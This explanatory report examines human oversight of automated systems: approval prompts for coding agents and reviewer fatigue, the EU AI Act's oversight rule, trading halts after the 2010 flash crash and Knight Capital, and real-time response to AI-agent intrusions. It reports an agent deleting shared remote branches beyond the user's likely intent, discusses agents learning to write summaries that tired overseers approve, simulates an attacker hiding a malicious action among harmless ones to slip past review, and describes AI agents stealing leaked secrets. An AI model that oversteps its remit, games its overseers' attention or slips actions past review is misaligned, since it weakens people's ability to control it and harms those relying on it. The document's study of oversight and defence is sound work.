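Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. That rate alone does not show that many of them click without reading, although Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 percent. A reviewer who rejects 3 percent of commands at random also approves 97 percent, but catches only 3 percent of the dangerous ones. The planted command is much better evidence because the experimenters knew it should be rejected.

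Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans for whole tasks, compared with 3 percent of single commands. This might suggest that people should review plans instead of single commands. Some tools, including the coding agent Devin, already work this way, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). One plan can replace dozens of approval prompts, and the user usually sees it before getting tired.

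But a user may reject a plan for reasons other than danger, such as wanting a smaller change or a different library. Plans probably also give people more to disagree with than single commands do. The 39 percent figure does not measure how many rejected plans were dangerous, or how many dangerous plans people approved. Anthropic would have to plant dangerous steps in plans to find out, and it reported no such test.

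A good plan can also lead to a bad command. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent deleted branches from the shared remote copy, although the user may have meant only the local ones. A plan to "delete old branches" would have looked fine. Reviewing a plan is a form of validation and cannot replace verifying the commands, which may not follow the plan or may have effects that are missing from it.

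### Showing people the consequences

A clearer approval prompt may help people who are still paying attention. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless by themselves. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, and the problem is visible only in the earlier steps.

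Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays:

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

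The study measured how often people rejected both unsafe requests (hits) and safe ones (false alarms), so it can show whether they became better at telling the two apart or only more suspicious. Their ability to tell them apart, measured by d′, rose from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.8 with the last display. Most of the improvement came from the extra information. The benefit of rearranging the same facts is uncertain, with a plausible range from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more.

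With the short description, people rejected 45 percent of the unsafe requests, far more than the 13.6 percent in Anthropic's experiment. The tasks were different, but these volunteers also made only 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests, and few developers work in conditions that make unsafe requests so easy to catch. At the median times above, 200 prompts would take 54 minutes with the short description and 111 minutes with the last display, so careful prompts are practical only if there are fewer of them.

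### A reviewer who gets tired

A simple model shows how asking about everything can be less safe than asking selectively. An agent takes 200 actions in a day, and the dangerous ones are spread evenly through it. The reviewer catches 90 percent of dangerous actions among the first 50 requests. After that, the catch rate falls by one percentage point with each request until it reaches 10 percent:

r(n) = max(0.10, 0.90 − 0.01 × (n − 50)) for n > 50

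where r(n) is the chance of catching a dangerous action at request number n. If the reviewer sees all 200 actions, the average catch rate is (50 × 0.90 + 80 × 0.495 + 70 × 0.10) / 200, or 46 percent. The three terms cover the alert period, the decline and the time spent at the lowest rate.

Now suppose that a filter ranks the actions by risk, shows the reviewer only the riskiest ones and lets the others go ahead:

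| Requests shown | Share of dangerous actions shown | Average catch rate | Share of all dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| 50 | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| 100 | 90% | 77% | 70% |
| 200 | 100% | 46% | 46% |

Showing the reviewer 50 requests stops 72 percent of the dangerous actions, even though a fifth of those actions never reach the reviewer. This result depends on how quickly the reviewer tires and how well the filter selects actions. A reviewer who never got tired would stop 90 percent by seeing everything. If the filter picked 50 actions at random, the reviewer would stop only 22.5 percent.

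Anthropic's results suggest that reviewers perform much worse. If people catch 17 percent of dangerous commands in the first 50 prompts and 5 percent after that, they stop 8 percent when they see all 200 prompts and about 14 percent when they see only the 50 the filter selects. Asking less often still helps, but even fresh reviewers in that experiment missed about five out of six dangerous commands, so fatigue explains only part of the problem. Besides fewer requests, these reviewers would need better prompts or an automatic check.

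In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) explored the same idea in a simulation with 125 actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. The simulated reviewer is perfect up to a certain number of requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request until its reliability falls to 20 percent. A language model scored the risk of most of the hard-to-judge actions.

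| Requests before fatigue begins | Safest share to send for review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These results come from a simulation with no human reviewers. As Turan acknowledges, the benefit of asking for approval less often follows from the assumption that reviewers get tired. The simulation does not show what share of actions a real team should send for review. Three language-model personas that labelled the same actions agreed only moderately about which ones were risky, so it would also be hard to build a filter whose risk ranking everyone accepts.

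He also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the system sent 88 percent of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40 percent of the time. When it sent 26 percent, the attack did not work until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions. An attacker can therefore exploit a policy of asking the reviewer about almost everything.

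Another way to reduce the number of prompts is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated area where it can act freely without reaching the rest of the computer or the network. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's own figure that sandboxing cut prompts by 84 percent, which would reduce 200 prompts to 32. The people who set up the sandbox have to get its boundaries right, but they can do that once, before the work starts.

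### How many agents one person can supervise

Developers often run several agents at once. Robotics researchers use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many machines one person can keep busy:

N = NT / IT + 1

Here NT, the neglect time, is how long an agent can work usefully by itself, and IT, the interaction time, is how long the person must spend with it before it can continue. If an agent works for nine minutes and then needs three minutes of attention, N = 9/3 + 1 = 4. While the first agent works, the developer has just enough time to attend to the other three.

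People also need time to remember what each agent was doing. If that takes another minute and a half, the interaction time rises to 4.5 minutes and N falls to 3. Frequent approval prompts reduce N further. When an agent works for 30 seconds between prompts and the developer takes 16.3 seconds to answer, as people did with Hossain and colleagues' shortest display, N is 2.8, so the developer can keep up with two agents. With the display that shows consequences, N is 1.9, so the developer can keep up with only one.

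The formula assumes that requests arrive evenly and that the developer does nothing else. It also gives the number of agents a person can keep working, which may be more than the person can supervise safely. Four agents that each send a prompt every two minutes produce 50 prompts in 25 minutes, whereas one agent would take 100 minutes. By the 50th prompt, Anthropic's testers caught only about 5 percent of dangerous commands.

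Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this problem oversight saturation in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. They recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and, if requests exceed it, slowing the agents down, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers. They also suggest inserting known errors into the stream of requests and comparing how many errors reviewers catch under normal load with how many they catch when they have enough time. This would measure the capacity that the fan-out formula leaves out.

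### Reviewing code under a productivity target

As a second safeguard, many teams have a colleague review finished code before it joins the main program, though reviewers also have limited time. The author submits the changes as a pull request, and the reviewer can comment on it, ask for changes or approve it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. It analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

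The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total volume grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
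| Reviewed by an automatic tool | About 19% | About 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |

Because total volume tripled, these percentages don't show how much some of the counts changed. For every 100 pull requests the company had before, it later had about 310. The number with no human review rose ninefold, from 11 to 99. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without any comment roughly doubled. Each reviewer seems to have had time for a fixed amount of detailed work and to have approved the rest more quickly.

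A reviewer who approves code without commenting may still have read it, since good code may need no comment. Reversals of earlier changes did not become more common, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But these measures would miss a security flaw that nobody has found yet, or code that will be hard to maintain. Developers also chose when to adopt AI, and the study covered one company with generous budgets and many new projects, so other companies may see different results. The company's target counted merged pull requests, which did not reflect the decline in human review.

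### Designing the work around the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that companies should take the needs of the people who oversee agents as seriously as the agents' capabilities. They say that relying on agents erodes overseers' judgement, much as automation eroded the skills of Bainbridge's plant operators. If developers then train agents on users' approvals, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that tired people approve. This last claim is a prediction, although the 2024 experiments on training with human feedback found something similar when evaluators had little time.

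They propose six groups of measures:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Users record their own decision before seeing the agent's |
| Decision design | Users review related actions together, after automatic checks |
| Behavioural monitoring | Managers plant errors and look for falling review times |
| Training and exercises | Users regularly do the work without AI |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation and shared shifts |
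| Role design | Overseers have the right expertise and do not gain from approving |

Some of these measures conflict with each other. Extra questions slow each review, so they are practical only when better decision design has already reduced the number of reviews. Planted errors measure attention more directly than approval rates or review times do, but planting them is also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. Most of the other measures come from research outside coding and remain largely untested with people supervising coding agents.

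One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions the person is responsible for. Wu and colleagues do cite some evidence of adaptation. In records from millions of Claude Code sessions, experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users seem to be moving from in the loop to on the loop, though it is unclear whether they interrupt at the right moments.

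Another objection is that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. Anthropic's results weaken the case for having a person approve every command, but not the case for having people review irreversible actions or decide what the automatic check should block.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, as well as AI that serves a safety function in regulated products such as medical devices. The requirement would not normally apply to a coding agent that helps a company build an ordinary website.

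The requirement does not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas of use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Providers will have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to:

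- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs of trouble
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a stop button or similar control

Mitchell and colleagues want much the same abilities, but they point out that rules of this kind barely address whether people can realistically use those abilities at every decision. Article 14 sets no maximum workload or minimum rate for catching errors. Its most specific staffing rule covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. In most cases, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

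Knowing about automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself, since warnings did not protect Google DeepMind's raters from it. A command that deletes a database can finish before anyone reaches for a stop button. For such commands, an overseer needs an approval gate or an automatic block before the action, or a backup to restore the data from afterwards.

Regulators can cite the word "effectively" when asking for evidence. A provider could plant dangerous requests among ordinary ones, at the workload overseers will face in practice, and report the catch rate and the false alarms. If the overseers stopped only one dangerous request in seven, as Anthropic's testers did, the provider would struggle to show that their oversight was effective.

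## Stopping automated trading: the 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital

A coding agent can wait for its user because little changes in the meantime, but share prices keep moving while a trader thinks. Trading programs also place thousands of orders in the time a person needs to read one, so nobody could approve each order. Instead, exchanges stop matching buyers with sellers for a few seconds or minutes when prices move too far or too fast.

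### The sell order of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by about 5 percent in a few minutes and then recovered most of that loss, an event now called the flash crash. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, investigated. According to their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. The E-Mini, which trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies.

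The company used a program that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and the sale took about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that considered price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

As a specification, the 9 percent rule treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. High-frequency traders, who use software to buy and resell very quickly, probably bought many of the first contracts. They soon began to sell them, which raised the volume, and the program responded by selling faster. In about 15 seconds from 2:45:13, these traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Under the rule, those 27,000 contracts called for the sale of another 2,430.

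Meanwhile, other buyers withdrew. The buy orders waiting in the E-Mini market shrank to about $58 million, less than 1 percent of that morning's level.

### The five-second pause

CME's computers stopped E-Mini trading at 2:45:28. Many traders use stop orders, which become orders to sell once the price falls to a stated level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next stop order. CME's Stop Logic checked whether the stop orders about to take effect would move the price by more than six index points, or about 0.6 percent. If so, it suspended matching for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, so new buyers could arrive before the next sale.

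Trading resumed at 2:45:33. The price steadied and soon began to rise.

The five-second pause in trading was as long as the standard pilot takes to begin a manoeuvre after a collision warning. That is far too short for a fund manager to work out why a market has collapsed, so the pause probably gave time mainly to other programs. CME's staff had authorised it in advance by deciding when trading should stop and for how long.

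### Did the pause cause the recovery?

CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, said that the pause let traders supply liquidity (orders that others can trade against), "ultimately leading to the market rally". CME had an interest in this explanation, but the timing supports it. The program behind the large sale had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. It sold the other 40,000 in roughly the next six minutes, at more than twice its earlier average rate, while prices were rising, so the end of the sale cannot explain the recovery.

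The buyers might have returned anyway. Pauses follow extreme price falls, and a fall caused by a shortage of buyers often reverses once low prices attract new ones. Suppose that 80 out of 100 such falls would reverse within minutes without a pause. If an exchange paused trading in all 100 and 85 recovered, all 85 would look like successes, but the pause would have made the difference in only about five. The recovery on 6 May could have been of either kind, and there is no way to observe what would have happened that day without the pause.

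According to CFTC staff data reported in FIA's *Special report CFTC and SEC hold first meeting joint advisory committee*, the gap between the best buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal after the pause, but far fewer orders were waiting than before.

The pause in futures trading may have ended the fall in futures prices, but much of the worst trading in individual shares came afterwards. Many firms' programs had stopped automatically so that staff could assess the market. Each stop made sense for the firm, but together they left some shares with almost no buyers. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices more than 60 percent away from those of moments earlier. Some shares sold for a penny because the only remaining bids were placeholders that nobody had expected to use.

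According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a joint advisory committee to the two regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well but warned that it might be too short after major news.

### Knight Capital's missing server

Knight Capital handled about 10 percent of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its order router, SMARS, cost it more than $460 million. SMARS took customers' orders, called parent orders, and sent smaller child orders to exchanges to fill them. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure back nine years:

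1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg had a counter that stopped it from sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.
2. In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once switched on Power Peg.
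3. In the last days of July, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Knight did not require anyone to check the installation, and nobody noticed.
4. On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete.

From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so staff had 89 minutes to investigate without losing money. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

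Senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened, but nobody could quickly tell where the positions came from because the account held trades from several sources. In situation awareness terms, the staff had perception without comprehension. The monitoring screen gave no alerts, did not show the account's limits, and lagged when trading was heavy.

Technicians looked for the fault while SMARS continued to trade. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly. The incoming orders still carried the flag, so they activated Power Peg on those servers too. Undoing the latest change works only if that change caused the fault, though it is a reasonable first guess when a system fails on launch day. Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have stopped the orders whatever the cause, but Knight had no procedure for deciding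 when to disconnect it.

### What a preset limit would have saved

In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. It left Knight with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and $3.15 billion of shares that it had sold without owning. The average loss was

$460 million / 45 minutes = $10.2 million per minute

or about $170,000 per second. Knight realised the loss as it got rid of these positions, so a limit on realised losses might have reacted late. A limit on the size of the positions would have reacted sooner. Together they came to $6.65 billion, so they grew by an average of $2.46 million per second.

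Knight had set a $2 million position limit on the account where they appeared, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. At the average rate, SMARS would have passed that limit in 0.8 seconds. If a connected limit had stopped trading after a short delay, the loss would have been roughly

loss = 0.069 × (L + r × d)

where L is the limit, r is the rate at which positions grow, d is the delay, and 0.069 is Knight's final loss divided by its final position. The table assumes a 10-second delay.

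| Position limit | Time to reach the limit | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 s | $1.8 million |
| $100 million | 41 s | $8.6 million |
| $500 million | 3 min 23 s | $36 million |
| No connected limit | Never | $460 million |

The true losses under a limit would probably have been even lower, because small positions are easier to sell without moving the price. The exact limit matters less than whether it is connected, since even the $500 million limit would have prevented over 90 percent of the loss.

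If a limit is so low that ordinary business sometimes exceeds it, the broker will cut off its customers for no reason. But Knight already used automatic limits to shut down certain strategies in one of its trading groups. A rule that came into force in 2011 also required brokers to block orders that would exceed preset limits. SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the first case under that rule, without admitting or denying the findings.

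The year before, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used test data in live trading. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether its other systems could send faulty orders.

### Price bands and halts today

In June 2010, US regulators introduced a five-minute trading halt for any covered share whose price moved 10 percent within five minutes. The rule applied across all US stock markets (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). The halt began only after trades had moved the price. Its replacement, limit up-limit down, prevents trades outside a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes.

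For most large companies' shares above $3, the LULD Plan sets the band at 5 percent above and below the average price. If the average is $25, the share can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. The band is 10 percent for most other shares above $3 and wider for cheaper ones. The band for large companies doubles in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

If the lowest price at which anyone will sell falls to the bottom of the band, trading enters a limit state. Unless buyers accept those offers or sellers withdraw them within 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading for five minutes, and it can extend the pause by another five. The same rule applies if the highest price anyone will pay rises to the top of the band.

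Because the band follows the average, only sudden moves trigger a pause. A share that falls 1 percent every minute stays roughly 2.5 to 3.5 percent below its reference price, which is within a 5 percent band. It would lose 45 percent in an hour without a pause.

Market-wide halts instead depend on how far the market has fallen from the previous day's close. CertFuel, a training site for brokers, gives the thresholds as falls of 7, 13 and 20 percent in the S&P 500. CME has its own stops for futures, including dynamic circuit breakers, which limit how far a price can move within a set period, usually an hour.

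| Mechanism | Trigger | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|
| Limit up-limit down | Share stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | 5 minutes, extendable |
| Market-wide, first two levels | S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. | 15 minutes |
| Market-wide, third level | S&P 500 falls 20% | Rest of the day |
| CME dynamic circuit breaker | Future moves beyond its set range | 2 minutes, or 5 seconds near the close |

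None of these mechanisms measures how much a single firm has bought. Of the 154 stocks that Knight traded by mistake, only 37 moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half the trading. A broker can therefore ruin itself while most prices stay within their bands, so it also needs its own limits.

### Do pauses help?

The best evidence in favour of pauses comes from Tokyo. Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, studied the 500 most valuable companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2014 to 2021. Paused shares were already more volatile than others, so a direct comparison would be misleading. Kasahara and Yamada instead used the fact that Tokyo sets its thresholds in yen. If the threshold is 30 yen, a share priced at 1,000 yen can fall 3 percent before trading pauses, but one priced at 1,400 yen can fall only about 2.1 percent. If both fall 2.5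 percent, trading pauses only in the second, for a reason that has little to do with the company.

Kasahara and Yamada found that pauses reduced later volatility and narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices. During the pauses, traders placed orders against the original price move. However, the benefits were smaller in the conditions of a flash crash, when shares are volatile and have recently lost value, and especially when the whole market is falling. Most of the pauses also came at the morning opening, and a Tokyo pause can end as soon as enough opposing orders arrive.

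Evidence from the US is less favourable. Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How effective are trading pauses?*, compared pauses on Nasdaq with similar price moves from before the rules existed. Prices became more informative during a pause, but afterwards volatility rose and liquidity fell. Kasahara and Yamada object that the market may have changed in other ways between the two periods. The studies also cover different kinds of pause, so both results could be correct.

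A threshold can also make a fall worse before the price reaches it. A trader who planned to sell tomorrow may sell now for fear that a halt will prevent the sale. If many traders do this, they push the price towards the threshold, which gives others more reason to sell early. Economists call this the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) built a model in which volatility and trading rise sharply as a market-wide halt approaches, and their data supported these predictions. In the model, a halt can leave investors better or worse off overall.

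Circuit breakers worked less well in China in January 2016. A 5 percent fall in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day. Both happened on 4 January and again on 7 January, and regulators then suspended the rule. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts delayed price discovery and added to volatility. The two thresholds were probably too close together, since a further fall of only two percentage points after the first halt would shut traders out for the day. The first two US thresholds are six points apart. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes triggering halts by volatility instead of a price level, which weakens the magnet effect in its model.

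### Stopping everyone at once

A trading pause gives people time to respond only if it applies across markets. On 6 May 2010, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares, but orders could still go to other exchanges. Under the limit up-limit down rules, a pause declared by the listing exchange applies to all US stock markets. Traders who cannot sell shares may sell index futures instead, so CME coordinates its price limits with the market-wide halts in stock trading.

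Exchanges can pause trading because trades depend on their computers and because a stopped market is fairly safe, although investors who urgently need cash may suffer. By contrast, an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air while its pilots think, and a company that freezes its own computers during a cyber attack leaves the intruder's running.

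## Responding to a cyber attack in real time

A company under attack cannot pause the intruder the way an exchange can pause trading, so the intruder keeps working while staff read the alert. In 2026 the intruder is sometimes an AI agent that corrects its own mistakes within seconds.

### How fast intruders move

Most intrusions follow roughly the same steps:

1. The attacker gets in, often with a stolen password or through a known flaw that nobody has repaired.
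2. The attacker looks around to see what the account or computer can reach.
3. The attacker obtains wider permissions, such as an administrator's.
4. The attacker moves to other computers.
5. The attacker steals data, or encrypts it and demands a ransom.

Breakout time is how long an attacker takes to move from the first computer they break into to others. According to AI CERTs, a training company, the 2026 report from the security vendor CrowdStrike gives a median breakout time of 29 minutes and a fastest time of 27 seconds. CrowdStrike called its figure for the previous year, 48 minutes, an average. If the 29 minutes is also an average rather than a median, a few slow intrusions probably raise it above the typical attacker's time.

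The 2026 report from Mandiant, Google's incident response business, puts the median time between a break-in and its discovery at 14 days, based on the company's own investigations. In cases where one criminal group broke in and passed its access to another, the median handover took 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022. Mandiant sells protection against fast attackers and counts only the intrusions it sees.

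The 14 days measure how long victims take to notice an intruder, not how long the intruder needs. During that time, a machine with permission to act at once would do no better than a person, because neither has an alert to act on.

### Five minutes from search to theft

On 5 November 2026, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* described attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub, a code-sharing site, for application secrets (passwords that programs use to sign in to other services). ARTEX is an open-source AI framework for testing a system's defences. Its user states a goal in plain language, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps.

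Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) describes one theft by an AI agent. The agent searched public code, found a secret and signed in to Microsoft's cloud as the application that owned it. It then sent a batch of requests to Azure Key Vault, an online store for passwords and keys, but they failed because they used the wrong version of the vault's interface. About 28 seconds later, the agent succeeded with the right version. It began extracting data five minutes after it started searching.

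Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out that this was a single observed case, not an average. Accounts also differ on the tool. Help Net Security places the theft in the ARTEX campaign, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says Microsoft attributed it only to agentic software in general.

The defender had much less than five minutes to respond. The search happened on GitHub, where the victim would not have seen it. The sign-in used a valid secret, so it looked like normal application activity. The failed requests, which came 28 seconds before the successful ones, may have been the first clear sign of trouble.

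The victim may have had months before the attack to revoke the leaked secret. A leaked secret works until somebody revokes it, and deleting it from the code does not help, because GitHub keeps earlier versions. GitGuardian, the company behind the Help Net Security article, gave an ARTEX agent a test repository containing nine secrets. In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight, including one that a programmer had removed in the next revision. GitGuardian also retested secrets that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64 percent still worked in January 2026. The company has a commercial interest in these results because it sells tools that find leaked secrets, but revoking a secret early is plainly easier than responding to an attack within 28 seconds.

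Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a warning, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), on 24 November. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, none of which used new kinds of weakness. The NCSC considers the tools fast, cheap and exhaustive, but also noisy and so easy to detect, at least until someone builds stealthier ones.

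Cheap agents also let one group attack many victims at once. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, CrowdStrike says a group it calls Vapor Panda used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in 11 days, or about 18 a day. However, Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* cites a campaign against East Asian universities in which some long attempts failed.

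### One attack beside a human response

Suppose a company's security team handles an alert in five stages. The five-minute target for acknowledging an alert is an example from Eurasia Review, and the other times below are illustrative.

| Stage | Duration | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| System raises an alert | 1 min | 1 min |
| Analyst acknowledges it | 5 min | 6 min |
| Analyst investigates | 15 min | 21 min |
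| Manager approves containment | 10 min | 31 min |
| Engineer cuts off the account or computer | 2 min | 33 min |

Even if the team's response time had started with the agent's search on GitHub, the theft Microsoft described would have begun a minute before the analyst opened the alert. Dropping the manager's approval would have saved ten minutes but would not have changed the outcome.

Approval matters more against an attacker who needs 29 minutes to reach a second computer. The full chain takes 33 minutes, but removing the manager cuts it to 23, which is fast enough to stop the attacker. The FBI has reported that some ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. If one of those took two hours and the team noticed it near the start, the team could contain it with every approval in place.

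Full automation alone is not fast enough either. If the system takes a minute to raise an alert, even an instant automated response comes too late to act in the 28 seconds between the agent's failed and successful requests.

### What a queue adds

The table assumes that the analyst is free. If alerts arrive at random and one analyst handles them in order, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait:

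wait = h × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where h is the average handling time and ρ is the share of the analyst's time that alerts take up. Suppose the average alert takes 10 minutes, because most are harmless and quick to dismiss.

| Alerts per hour | Share of time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 10 min |
| 4 | 67% | 20 min |
| 5 | 83% | 50 min |
| 5.5 | 92% | 110 min |

Going from four alerts an hour to five adds a quarter to the work but makes the wait two and a half times as long. The response in the example would then take 83 minutes instead of 33, although the analyst still has ten free minutes an hour. The formula assumes that handling times vary a lot. If every alert took exactly 10 minutes, the waits would be half as long. It also assumes that the analyst never gets careless, but the people who approved coding agents' commands did.

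A team that measures only time to acknowledgement may miss long delays, because an analyst can click "acknowledge" within five minutes and leave the alert in the queue for another fifty. Sorting alerts by severity helps when the system ranks them well, but a sign-in with a valid secret could easily rank near the bottom. Grouping related alerts is probably more useful against noisy agents, since the analyst then sees one agent's hundreds of failed requests as a single case.

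### Writing a response in advance

A company that cannot respond in time with people can authorise some actions beforehand. Global Security Mag's *AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders* quotes Jacob Krell, a director at the security company Suzu Labs, who recommends pre-approved classes of low-risk, reversible actions with a tested way to undo them. He would keep human approval for changes whose effects are broad or uncertain. A pre-authorised response to the key vault theft might look like this:

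| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Detection confidence | An application account makes ten failed vault requests within five seconds from an address it has never used |
| Permitted action | Suspend that account's access to the vault |
| Limit on spread | Suspend no more than three accounts an hour without a person |
| Rollback | Restore access after 30 minutes unless an analyst extends the suspension |
| Human review | An analyst examines every suspension the same day |

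Detection confidence is the probability that an alert is real, which can be far lower than the detector's accuracy. Suppose one sign-in in 10,000 is malicious, and a detector flags 99 percent of malicious sign-ins and 1 percent of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 sign-ins, it will almost always flag the malicious one, along with about 100 harmless ones, so only about 1 percent of its alerts are real. A rule that requires several unusual signs together, as the vault rule does, raises this probability but can miss an attacker who shows only one.

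The permitted action should be the narrowest one that can contain the attack. Suspending the account everywhere might take down a website that customers are using, while suspending only the account's access to the vault may let most of the site keep running. Help Net Security advises teams to find out which applications depend on a secret before replacing it. Nobody can do that in 28 seconds, so teams have to do it before an attack.

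Limiting how many accounts the rule can suspend without a person's approval protects the company from the detector's mistakes. If a change to the network gives every application a new address and causes a burst of errors, the rule will suspend only three accounts, and a person will decide about the rest. The drawback is that an intruder with four stolen accounts will keep one until a person suspends it.

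Rollback can also let an intruder back into the vault before anyone has looked at the alert, because the rule restores access after 30 minutes and the average wait for an analyst is 50 minutes when five alerts arrive an hour. The company could have analysts review suspensions first. It could also make suspensions last until an analyst responds, but false alarms would then take longer to correct.

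The NCSC has proposed a way to estimate the risk of a defensive action, so that organisations can automate the least risky actions first. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, these often involve advising a person instead of changing a system. Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, warns that proving that an action is low-risk needs more research. For example, before a machine closes a network route, the organisation should be able to show that it knows every route its clients use.

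### When to act without approval

Whether a machine should act or wait for a person depends on the result of each choice if the attack is real and if it is not. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, L the extra loss if the company waits for approval, and C the loss from taking the action by mistake.

| | Real attack (probability p) | False alarm (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | Damage already done | C |
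| Wait for approval | Damage already done + L | None |

Acting now saves L if the attack is real and costs C if it isn't. It is the better choice on average when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C / (C + L)

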